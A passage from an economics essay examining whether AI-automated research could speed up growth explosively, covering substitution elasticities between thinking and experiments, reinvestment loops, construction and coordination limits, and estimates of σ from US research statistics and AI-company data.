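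Jones and Tonetti also apply their formula to a sudden shock. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by only about 19 percent. This calculation holds everything else fixed, so it assumes that the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they could all move to the remaining tasks at no loss, as money does in Benjamin Jones's laboratory, the same σ would give a gain of 78 percent. The actual gain would probably fall between these two figures, and move closer to the higher one as people retrain.

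In their simulations of the future, automation leads to more automation. Ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Machines throughout the economy improve at the historical pace of private business in one version and at the pace of the computer industry in the other. Charles Jones (2026) presented updated figures in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In the business version, income per person in 2060 is only 15 percent above its old trend, while in the computer version, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040.

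The last few tasks determine growth in the very long run. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, and in the computer version income becomes infinite before 2060. But in the business version, no one could tell the two paths apart from growth statistics for the next 75 years.

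### Aiming innovation at the bottleneck

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that these simulations leave out the things AI optimists care about most. Jones and Tonetti model a single stock of ideas, whose growth improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In practice, companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. A single stock also can't represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from ideas about tractors. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

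Benjamin Jones's own result supports the objection about aiming research. When machines are 100 times as productive at half the tasks, an improvement in the other half is worth ten times as much as an equal improvement in the machines, so people have a strong reason to look for one. Finding one may still be hard, because the remaining tasks are often those that people have already tried hardest to improve. Concert halls have had good reasons to economise on musicians for over a century, but a quartet still needs four of them. Yet most people who listen to a quartet today listen to a recording, which lets one performance reach millions of people without the musicians playing any faster. Geneticists found a similar way around a slow task when they stopped mapping clones and let computers assemble the fragments. A task that is very hard to speed up can therefore stop being a bottleneck if people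 find another way to achieve most of its purpose.

An AI that improves itself until it is a thousand times better at the tasks it already does only moves down the rows of the first table, towards a limit of 4. To get past that limit, it has to learn to do more of the tasks or find cheaper ways to do the remaining ones. Optimists generally expect it to do both, so they disagree with Jones and Tonetti about how quickly the list of remaining tasks will shrink.

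Private business automated about 2 percent of its remaining tasks each year, but *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts robots that can do general human labour by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. That goes too far, because the same post expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and how much it does will depend on how easily other inputs can replace energy. Still, people can build power stations much faster than they can raise and train more people. The same is true of laboratories, but building more of them does not shorten the time each experiment takes.

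## Can the scarce inputs themselves be multiplied?

The maximum speed of research rises in step with the scarce input, so over a decade or two, the current limit may matter less than how quickly people can increase that input.

### How fast different inputs can grow

Some inputs do not grow. Astronomers who want to watch Venus cross the face of the Sun must wait until 2117, and a study of how mice age must wait for them to grow old. Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by looking in more places. Nobody can hurry the next supernova in our galaxy, but a telescope that watches many thousands of galaxies will see supernovae regularly. The rate of observations then depends on the number of telescopes, and people can build more. An input is accumulable if investment can raise its supply in this way.

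More specialised facilities can be built, but slowly. The Large Hadron Collider took about fourteen years from approval to its first beam. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the lead time for power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, ignoring permits, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Technicians take years to train, but the same paper suggests that people could move from thinking to running experiments, perhaps under AI managers, until robots can do the work. This could happen quickly because many scientists already have laboratory skills, but it would stop helping once every bench was in use.

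Money buys consumables and chips much faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. One company can expand its own stock faster than that for a while by outbidding its rivals, but the world's stock can grow only as fast as factories make chips.

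Better technique gets more experiments out of the same equipment. A laboratory that switches from 96-well plates to 384-well plates can run four times as many tests in the same incubator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that researchers will reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of labour into designing and analysing the experiments that remain. Gains from better design risk being counted twice, because any assumed value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiment, already includes them. Gains from the larger plates can be counted separately, because the plates save bench time regardless of how much thinking goes into the experiments.

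### A jump, then growth at the pace of the scarce input

When cognitive labour is unlimited and σ is below one, the CES function reduces to

Y = α^(1/ρ) · E

Research effort is then a fixed multiple of experimental inputs, E. It jumps once, to the ceiling, and afterwards grows as fast as E. σ affects the size of the jump but not the growth that follows.

If σ is 0.7, at the lower end of the range Growiec and colleagues estimate for American research, and thinking and experiments have equal weights, the jump is fivefold. The table compares laboratory capital growing 3.4 percent a year, an assumed rate for ordinary times, with capital growing much faster.

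| Growth of laboratory capital | At once | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% a year | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 5.0 | 6.6 | 20 | 81 |
| Doubling every year | 5.0 | 10 | 161 | 5,160 |

"At once" is a simplification, because at this σ it takes about 1,300 times today's thinking to get within 10 percent of the ceiling, and thinking must then grow as fast as the laboratories do to stay there.

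The top row is less impressive than it looks. If scientists and laboratories both grew by 3.4 percent a year before AI arrived, research effort grew at that rate before the jump and does so again afterwards. Because ideas get harder to find, the boost to the rate of discovery also fades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that implies φ of about −2.1 for the American economy, if parallel work involves no duplication (λ = 1). With that value, productivity growth at first rises fivefold, from 1.1 to 5.4 percent a year. Ten years later it is 2.5 percent, and it continues to fall towards 1.1. The economy eventually becomes about 69 percent more productive than it would have been, a worthwhile gain but only equal to 48 years of growth at the old rate.

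If laboratory capital instead doubles every year, productivity growth settles at about 25 percent a year. A permanent increase in the growth rate of science therefore requires experimental inputs to grow faster, and those inputs need funding.

### When discoveries pay for laboratories

Discoveries raise output, some of the output buys laboratories and chips, and these lead to more discoveries. Whether this loop can keep accelerating depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round.

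Suppose thinking is already unlimited and laboratories make up a constant share of the capital stock, K. People save a constant fraction of output, and nothing wears out. If A is productivity, then

Ȧ ∝ A^φ · K^λ and K̇ ∝ A · K^κ

where κ is the percentage by which output rises with one percent more capital. Start with productivity one percent higher. Output and investment rise, and the capital stock eventually ends up 1/(1−κ) percent higher. With κ at 0.42, the capital share that Jones and Tonetti report for 2023, this comes to 1.7 percent more capital. Each extra percent of capital, laboratories included, eventually raises productivity by λ/(1−φ) percent, or 0.32 percent with the values above. The original one percent has come back as 0.56 percent, and the next trip yields about 0.31. The loop more than doubles the benefit of a discovery, but it can't sustain an acceleration. For that,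 the gain has to come back at least slightly larger than it left, which means

λ / [(1−φ)(1−κ)] > 1

With the same values of φ and λ, κ would have to exceed 0.68.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that κ could go well beyond this. In the past, adding more machines eventually left too few workers to operate them. If AI and dexterous robots can do nearly all physical work, automated factories can build more factories, power plants and robots, so doubling the capital stock doubles output. Then κ equals one, and any improvement in efficiency makes growth accelerate, which the paper calls an industrial explosion. It predicts a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. It also predicts that the new power stations and chips would make AI more powerful in turn.

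In the paper's toy example of industrial growth, automated factories could double their number in two years if they did nothing else, but only three quarters of them work on building more factories. The total therefore grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every 2.5 years, as in the middle row of the table. In a second calculation, a $100,000 robot works around the clock, five times the hours of a worker paid $50,000 a year. It earns its owner $250,000 a year, less about $25,000 in running costs, so it pays for itself in under six months. The paper also mentions fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as a hint that much faster growth is physically possible.

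The robot calculation is good evidence that companies would want to buy robots, but weaker evidence of how fast they could make them. It also values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once there were hundreds of millions of robots. The factory example assumes that automated factories can make everything that goes into another factory. If they can make the walls and motors in months but the chips take years, chips will limit how fast industry can grow, just as too few benches limit the laboratory's work.

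### The general condition

Real economies have many loops of this kind. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which advances in one field help others and higher output finances more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

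Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition for AI. They list every stock that can build up (algorithms, data, and chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers) and define a matrix M. Each entry M_ij is the percentage by which one percent more of stock j raises the amount added to stock i each year. There is self-sustaining acceleration when

ρ(M) > 1

Here ρ(M) is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix and is unrelated to the substitution parameter ρ. If the stocks rise in suitable proportions, each one percent rise in them raises the yearly additions to them by ρ(M) percent. When ρ(M) is above one, the additions grow faster than the stocks, so growth rates increase. In the two-stock example above, ρ(M) is 0.77 when κ is 0.42 and 1.29 when κ is one.

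For AI, the condition can also be written as a sum. Let ε(X,Z) be the percentage by which X rises with one percent more Z, and let C be AI capabilities, A the efficiency of algorithms and Y output. T is training compute, D data, E experimental compute, and I the compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that acceleration sustains itself when

ε(Ȧ,C)·ε(C,A) / (1−ε(Ȧ,A))
+ ε(Y,C)·[ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
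+ ε(C,A)·ε(Y,C)·[ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,I)] / (1−ε(Ȧ,A)) > 1

The top line is the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms. The middle line covers money from AI that buys training chips and data, which improve AI directly. The bottom line covers money that buys chips for research, which then leads to better algorithms. (The formula assumes that these stocks grow in line with output, and that neither better algorithms nor the purchases in the middle line are enough to sustain acceleration by themselves.)

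If thinking and experiments are complements, ε(Ȧ,C) shrinks towards zero as AI thinking becomes abundant, and the software loop fades out. But ε(Ȧ,E) rises, because an extra experiment is worth more when it puts idle thinking to use. Acceleration then depends on whether AI earns enough to buy more chips, and on whether anyone can make them.

Cunningham and colleagues note that Y can be one AI company's revenue as well as a country's output, and that companies are already reinvesting in this way. They leave the economic loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect those loops to be slower. Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and automates 5 percent of work in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough,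 judgement-based odds that each loop alone could sustain acceleration: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for improvements in chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips, which also needs the most construction.

### Why complements need not prevent an explosion

The CES function with weights α and 1−α always gives a result between its two inputs, measured relative to their starting levels. If thinking grows a thousandfold and experiments a hundredfold, research effort grows at least a hundredfold, even when σ is zero. So if every input grows explosively, research effort does too, and σ only determines how closely its growth follows that of the slowest input. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

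In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, each one percent improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. The share never reaches zero, but at the paper's σ of 0.61, halving the share raises the ceiling for a fixed number of people almost sixfold, if those people can move to the remaining tasks.

The argument depends heavily on every input being multiplied. Suppose elapsed biological time is a third input, with equal weights and σ still at 0.7. If thinking and equipment grow without limit but time stays fixed, research effort cannot exceed 13 times its starting level. If the weight on time is only a tenth, the limit is 215 times. Nobody knows the right weight, because laboratories don't buy time and so it has no cost share. Research on human ageing needs a great deal of biological time, while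 mathematics may need none.

### Time to build

The equations above also assume that investment becomes a working laboratory immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this assumption for AI systems that build their successors, using "generation time" to mean the time one system takes to build the next. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

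For example, suppose new laboratories always take two years to build. The first round of building doubles their number, the next multiplies it by four, the next by eight, and so on. After ten years there are 32,768 times as many laboratories as at the start. This path has no singularity, because the number never becomes infinite in finite time, but the growth is still fast enough to concern anyone worried about rapid change. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite.

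Construction time matters more at the beginning. In this example, AI has to work with the existing laboratories for two years, and a σ of 0.7 limits research effort to five times its old level, however many discoveries the AI could finance. Two people who agree about σ and about the world in 2050 could still disagree strongly about the first few years if they expect different construction times.

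### Dividing the work

Even unlimited laboratories might not be enough. A company that doubles everything in a car factory can make twice as many cars, but if it doubles everything in a research institute, the two halves may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that growth models underestimate this problem.

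The usual models give parallel work diminishing returns through the exponent λ, but with any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means to divide and coordinate the work and combine the results.

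Whole-genome shotgun sequencing seems a good example from laboratory science. Random fragments can go through any number of machines in any order, so the method made it much easier to use many machines at once. Trammell's own example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

The effect of automating research with AI depends on how fast these means improve. If they keep up with the growing supply of research inputs, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

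*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a calculation, credited to Trammell, that shows how much could depend on the formula linking research effort to progress. The paper argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade, and its conservative scenario has research effort growing ten-million-fold over that decade. With λ at 0.75, an immediate increase of that size would make discovery about 180,000 times as fast. If progress instead rises with the logarithm of effort, productivity growth goes from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, a 13-fold increase. Both formulas fit the response to one percent more researchers equally well. The paper concedes that its case "no longer seems clear" under the logarithmic assumption if ideas also get harder to find. Trammell proposes a stricter limit, a ceiling on the rate of progress at any given moment, which the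 logarithm lacks.

For AI research, Trammell describes two limits. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs, but shortening each run requires faster chips. The other limit is coordination, since a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI should coordinate better than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and logs instantly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but thinks shortages of researchers and equipment have usually mattered more in the past. There is hardly any evidence on how large the gain would be. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

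In an interview on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, Trammell added that leaving out this limit could make forecasts too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. People coordinate badly because each person can pass on only a little of what they know. If that has been slowing research, one very large AI system could achieve more than thousands of separate people doing the same amount of thinking, and research could speed up more than we would predict by counting researchers.

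## What do national research statistics say about substitution?

The speed ceilings so far are all based on an assumed value of σ. A few economists have tried to estimate it for research as a whole, using decades of national statistics on patents, research spending and pay.

### Estimating σ from prices and quantities

The basic method measures how much more equipment per scientist laboratories buy when salaries rise relative to equipment prices. But better software can also lead them to buy more. Suppose prices stay the same, σ is one half, and better software makes each scientist 10 percent more productive. The laboratory is now short of equipment, so it buys about 5 percent more per scientist. An analyst who didn't know about the software could easily mistake this for a response to prices.

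With w for the salary and p for the price of equipment, as before, the two effects add up to

growth of E/L = σ · (growth of w/p) + (1−σ) · (g_L − g_E)

Here g_L is the yearly growth in what a scientist can do, and g_E is the same for a unit of equipment. Economists can observe prices and quantities, but not g_L or g_E.

Whether American data imply that researchers and capital are substitutes or complements depends on how fast the productivity of each grew. According to Growiec and colleagues, research capital per researcher grew about 1.3 percent a year between 1968 and 2019, and researchers' real wages grew about 0.85 percent. For simplicity, we can treat the price of using capital as constant. If the productivity of researchers and capital grew at the same rate, σ is 1.5, and the two are substitutes. If researchers' productivity grew 2.7 percentage points a year faster, σ is 0.76, and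 they are complements.

Data on discoveries help only partly, because they constrain a weighted average of the two productivity trends, while the formula requires the gap between them. This is an instance of a general result, the Diamond-McFadden impossibility theorem, which shows that if productivity can follow any path, prices and quantities cannot determine σ. Every estimate from time series therefore depends on an assumption about the path of productivity.

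### The estimate of 0.7 to 0.8

Growiec and colleagues measure discoveries by new American patent applications. For labour, they count people in research-related occupations. Their main version includes scientists, engineers and programmers, but also dentists, pharmacists and physicians, whether or not they do any research. For capital, they use official figures on research investment, each year adding the new investment to 85 percent of the previous year's stock. The price of capital is the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds plus the 15 percent depreciation. This price rises from 17 to 20 percent when the real interest rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, but it doesn't change when microscopes get cheaper.

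They then jointly fit two equations, a CES function for patents and a formula for how spending divides between capital and labour. The result depends heavily on how they allow productivity to change over time.

| Researchers' productivity | Productivity of research capital | Estimate of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at a constant rate | Does not change | 0.84 |
| Growth can speed up or slow down | Does not change | 2.53 |
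| Grows at a constant rate | Grows at a constant rate | 0.74 |
| Growth can speed up or slow down | Growth can speed up or slow down | 0.99 |
| Grows at a constant rate | Follows a long wave around a trend | 0.79 |
| Same, with the weight on capital also estimated | Follows a long wave around a trend | 0.76 |

Growiec and colleagues have good statistical reasons to prefer the last two rows, which give the headline range of 0.7 to 0.8. In the first four rows, the errors persist for years at a time, which suggests that the equations are missing something. The fourth row has a further problem. Its σ is close to one, where the data can hardly distinguish better researchers from better equipment, and its estimate of researchers' productivity growth is −1.3 percent a year, with a standard error of 31 percentage points. The versions with a wave fit far better, even after a penalty for the extra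 parameters.

Patent applications grew slowly until the early 1980s, surged until the 2000s and then slowed again. The model also attributes these three phases mostly to the wave in the productivity of research capital. Growiec and colleagues point out that the surge coincided with the spread of computers and the internet, which universities adopted early. That explanation is plausible, but they also acknowledge that companies may have become keener to patent their inventions. If so, the model attributes to research capital some growth that came from a change in patenting habits.

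They re-estimate σ with other data. Limiting labour to scientists, engineers, and mathematical and computer occupations gives 0.81 to 0.84, and using official counts of research employment gives 0.64 to 0.69. Using only private research capital gives 0.79 to 0.82. A version that counts only highly cited patents and stops in 2009 gives estimates mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, though one is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

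The finding that σ is below one holds under quite a few changes, but a forecaster needs a more precise figure. Growiec and colleagues put a weight of one third on capital in most versions, because they found no reliable data on cost shares in research. With that weight, a σ of 0.64 implies a speed ceiling of 7, and a σ of 0.84 implies about 320. The standard error on their estimate of 0.79 is only 0.02, but it is calculated with the shape of the productivity paths held fixed, and changing that shape moves the estimate by much more.

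### Is research capital scarce?

Growiec and colleagues conclude that research has run short of capital rather than ideas. This conclusion depends on adjusting for productivity, because unadjusted capital grew 3.4 percent a year and the number of researchers only 2.1 percent. In their model with the wave and a fixed weight on capital, each researcher became about 1.1 percent more productive a year, and each unit of capital became on average 1.6 percent less productive. After the adjustment, labour grew about 3.2 percent a year and capital only 1.8 percent.

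These productivity trends depend on what counts as a discovery. When Growiec and colleagues use growth in total factor productivity instead of patents, their preferred versions still put σ below one, at about 0.6. But under this measure, researchers become 2.5 percent less productive every year, and capital also becomes less productive. This is much closer to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Growiec and colleagues argue that the measure reflects percentage growth rather than new ideas, and that obstacles elsewhere in the economy may keep companies from using new inventions.

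Other economists using American data also disagree about the trend. Fort and colleagues find that a one percent rise in a company's research spending went with 0.26 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48 percent more by the mid-2010s. Lashkari and Pearce (2026) instead relate research spending to productivity, across firms and industries, and find a stronger effect in the earlier period than in the full sample. They conclude that research has become less productive. Both results can be right if patents have become easier to produce but contribute less to productivity. However, Fort and colleagues find that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has not weakened.

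The dispute matters for σ because its estimate depends directly on productivity trends. The claim that σ is below one holds up reasonably well whether patents or productivity are used, but the claim that ideas are no harder to find depends on which measure is chosen.

### What the capital series counts

A more basic problem is that the capital data don't measure research capital as Growiec and colleagues describe it. They describe it as things like computing facilities and the Large Hadron Collider, and they justify the 15 percent depreciation rate by the large share of equipment in research. Their figures come from the research investment series of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates American GDP.

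Since 2013, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has treated research as an investment. A company that spends a year developing a drug has created an asset, the knowledge of how to make it. According to *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014), BEA uses the purchase price to value research that a company buys from someone else. Research that a company does for itself has no price, so BEA adds up the costs of producing it, including researchers' pay.

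BEA's *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2020) lists research separately from structures and equipment. When a laboratory buys a centrifuge, the purchase counts as equipment. The centrifuge enters the research figures only gradually, as its yearly depreciation adds to the cost of the laboratory's work.

An institute that spends $10 million a year on mathematicians' salaries and owns no equipment would eventually have about $67 million of research capital under the method that Growiec and colleagues use. Hiring more mathematicians would raise that figure, even though the institute would still own no equipment.

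According to a BEA guide to its new research statistics (Guci, Medeiros and van Duym, 2025), American research investment was about $1,003 billion in 2023, and the value added by people and organisations doing research was $702 billion. Most of the difference went on materials, energy and services. Value added consists of pay, depreciation, profits and some taxes. The comparison is rough, partly because of trade in research, but it suggests that pay is somewhat less than 70 percent of research investment and that equipment accounts for only part of the rest.

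The series thus accumulates research spending of every kind, which makes it closer to the stock of past research (A in the research production function) than to experimental inputs (E). A σ of 0.7 to 0.8 therefore describes how well today's researchers can make up for a smaller stock of past research rather than for a shortage of bench time. This also casts doubt on the conclusion about scarcity. If each unit of "capital" has become less productive, that may mean that a given amount of past research now helps less with the next discovery, much as if ideas were getting harder to find.

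If laboratories and equipment had always made up the same share of research spending, the series would grow at about the right rate and could still be a decent stand-in. Growiec and colleagues compare it with other databases and find very similar growth, but those databases also measure research as an asset. They don't replace the series with one for laboratory equipment in any of their checks.

Two smaller problems affect the same figures. The first is that BEA counts research on software as software investment and leaves it out of the research series to avoid counting it twice. This removed $62 billion from business research in 2012, about a fifth of the total, compared with around 3 percent in 1990. The labour data still include programmers, whose numbers grew enormously over the period, so the ratio of capital to labour misses some of the capital spending that went with them. The second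 problem is that, for years before 1953, BEA estimated business research mainly from the employment of scientists and engineers, so the early capital figures are little more than a count of people. This hardly matters for estimates that start in 1968, because with depreciation of 15 percent a year, only about 7 percent of the 1952 stock was left by then.

### Counting everything except people

Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, finds that the use of non-labour inputs to research has grown much faster than the research workforce. Ekerdt estimates that these inputs account for at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s.

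A calculation of this kind multiplies the growth of each input by its weight in research. If people and equipment had equal weights, for example, and equipment grew three times as fast, equipment would account for three quarters of the growth in research effort. This would be true even in a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling. The 77 percent is therefore good evidence that models with researchers as their only input leave out something large, but it doesn't by itself show whether thinking can replace experiments.

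Ekerdt also estimates σ, and the results suggest that the inputs are complements. Together with the growth rates, this would help explain why the growth of ideas has slowed. When σ is below one and one input grows faster than the other, growth in research effort gradually slows to the rate of the slower-growing input, which is people in Ekerdt's data. This happens even if ideas are no harder to find.

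Fort and colleagues cite both papers as suggesting that a decline in research capital makes ideas harder to find, but the two papers disagree about which input is holding research back. In the raw growth rates of both papers, the number of people grows more slowly than capital. Growiec and colleagues conclude, however, that researchers have become much more productive relative to capital, which makes capital the slower-growing input once productivity is counted.

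The difference matters for AI because the speed ceiling depends heavily on α, the weight on experimental inputs. If σ is below one, a shortage of people in research today implies a small α and a high ceiling, while a shortage of equipment implies a large α and a low ceiling. With σ at 0.75, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 125 to 8.

### Why not look at individual laboratories?

National figures give one observation a year, so 52 years of them provide little data for separating σ from two productivity trends. Comparing the thousands of laboratories would provide far more.

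The usual research statistics are poorly suited to measuring substitution because they don't show people and equipment separately. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, gives research spending and the number of full-time researchers as the typical measures of inputs. Fort and colleagues have data on every American company with employees, but they measure research inputs by spending or payroll, so their elasticities describe the return to research budgets as a whole. Economists have separated the two inputs for a handful of AI companies, for which Whitfill and Wu estimate σ between computing power and researchers.

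Better data exist for ordinary laboratories. American universities report their research spending, staff numbers and pay separately, and companies report the depreciation of the property and equipment they use for research. Guci and colleagues combine these sources in new accounts that separate research pay from other costs, though the accounts cover only 2012 to 2023.

Even with perfect accounts, substitution would be hard to measure because talent and equipment often increase together. A university that hires a famous chemist usually builds the chemist a laboratory as well, and good departments attract both people and equipment. If more discoveries follow, we can't tell which input mattered, or whether one could have replaced the other. Estimating σ requires something that changes the supply or price of one input without affecting the other.

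### Borrowing σ from factories

Few estimates exist for research, so many forecasters borrow one from studies of capital and labour in manufacturing or the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, for instance, comes from that literature. It contains thousands of estimates, based on decades of data on wages, machinery and output.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor vary widely. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to one for the Cobb-Douglas function to seem a fair approximation. After correcting for publication bias and weaknesses in method, they put the average at 0.3.

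Publication bias raises the average published estimate of the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity can't be negative, so a researcher who gets −0.4 from noisy data will assume that something went wrong and try again, while one who gets 1.8 from equally noisy data may well publish it. This bias accounts for at least half of the drop from 0.9 to 0.3. The rest comes mainly from studies that compare countries, or that leave out how firms respond to the price of capital.

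A second review, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), put the long-run elasticity for the American economy higher, between 0.45 and 0.87. Both reviews are evidence against a σ of one or more for ordinary production, but they leave a wide range of possible values. With equal weights, the speed ceiling is 1.3 at a σ of 0.3 and about 100 at a σ of 0.87.

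Probably none of these figures apply to thinking and experiments. Much factory labour is physical, and σ largely reflects how easily machines can take over manual work, as when a robot replaces a welder and produces the same weld. In research, more thought can often replace a measurement by removing the need for it. A chemist who finds an error in a theory may no longer need to run a hundred planned reactions, or may still need to run them all.

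The borrowed studies also divide inputs into labour and capital, which doesn't match the division between thinking and experiment. Technicians count as labour even if they only run experiments, while a computer that designs experiments counts as capital even though it does cognitive work. And an elasticity for a whole economy partly reflects customers switching between products, so it needn't match the elasticity inside one plant, let alone one laboratory. The borrowed figures make complementarity a reasonable starting guess for research, but they are a poor basis for choosing between an elasticity of 0.3 and one of 0.8.

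The table sets these estimates beside the ones for research.

| Source | σ | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and colleagues, patents | 0.76–0.79 | Researchers and accumulated research spending, US, 1968–2019 | "Capital" includes past researchers' pay |
| Growiec and colleagues, productivity growth | about 0.6 | The same inputs, with total factor productivity as output | Productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research |
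| Growiec and colleagues, highly cited patents | mostly 0.5–0.8 | The same inputs, with only influential patents as output | Ends in 2009, and one estimate could be one |
| Ekerdt | below one | Research workers and non-labour inputs, US | Says nothing about cognitive labour separately from technicians' work |
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 (0.9 before corrections) | Capital and labour in ordinary production | Not about research |
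| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45–0.87 | Capital and labour in the US economy, long run | Not about research |

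## What do data from AI companies say?

AI research is a good place to estimate σ between researchers and experiments directly, without using a stock of past research spending as a stand-in. AI companies run their experiments on chips, which have a market price per hour, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases on the industry, tracks which companies use them. Few laboratories in other fields could say how many hours of microscope time they used last year, or what an hour was worth.

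### Four companies over eleven years

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations is one company in one year, and OpenAI and DeepMind supply most of them. If companies keep their costs to a minimum, the compute they use per worker should depend on the price of workers relative to compute:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

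K is research compute, H is headcount, w is average pay and r is the rental price of a unit of computation. This equation is the logarithm of the earlier formula for the cheapest combination of inputs, so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Each company has its own constant, which removes permanent differences between companies.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When pay rose 10 percent relative to the price of computation, compute per worker rose about 28 percent. If this estimate is right, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, and there is no ceiling on how much research could speed up.

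This baseline version treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models a company is building. But a company that wants to improve a very large model may have to test its ideas on large models too. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a "frontier experiments" version, which measures experimental input by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

E = x · K/T

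T is training compute, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The equation to estimate becomes

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln T

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs thinking and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions, so more thinking without more of those experiments would add nothing.

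### Why the same data give opposite answers

Over these years compute became cheaper relative to workers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Buyers spend a larger share on an input when it gets cheaper and σ is above one, but also when it gets more expensive and σ is below one, because they can't easily replace it. So to tell whether σ is above or below one, we need to know whether experiments became cheaper or more expensive.

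Suppose pay stays the same, the price of computation halves, and the largest training runs become ten times as big. A company responds by using six times as much computation per worker. The σ implied by this response depends on the unit used. If the unit is computation, the price halved and the quantity per worker rose sixfold, which implies a σ of about 2.6. The same purchases imply a σ of about 0.3 if the unit is a near-frontier experiment, because the price per experiment rose fivefold and the number per worker fell by 40 percent.

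Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the method.

| Sample or method | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating chip prices differently lowers the baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution to 0.89. An elasticity below one implies weak complements rather than substitutes, though this estimate is only about one standard error from one.

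Much of the other data also involves guesswork. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and where financial statements were missing, Whitfill and Wu estimated pay from sources such as job advertisements. Chip prices fell for all four companies at around the same time, so the 27 observations provide less evidence than 27 independent ones would.

### What the one-third assumption does

Research compute is the weakest data series. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training compute. Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year, so research compute (K) is always a third of training compute (T). They call this a significant limitation. It is especially serious for the frontier-experiments version, because training compute then appears on both sides of the equation.

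Write b for the coefficient on ln T, replace K with T/3, and move headcount to the left:

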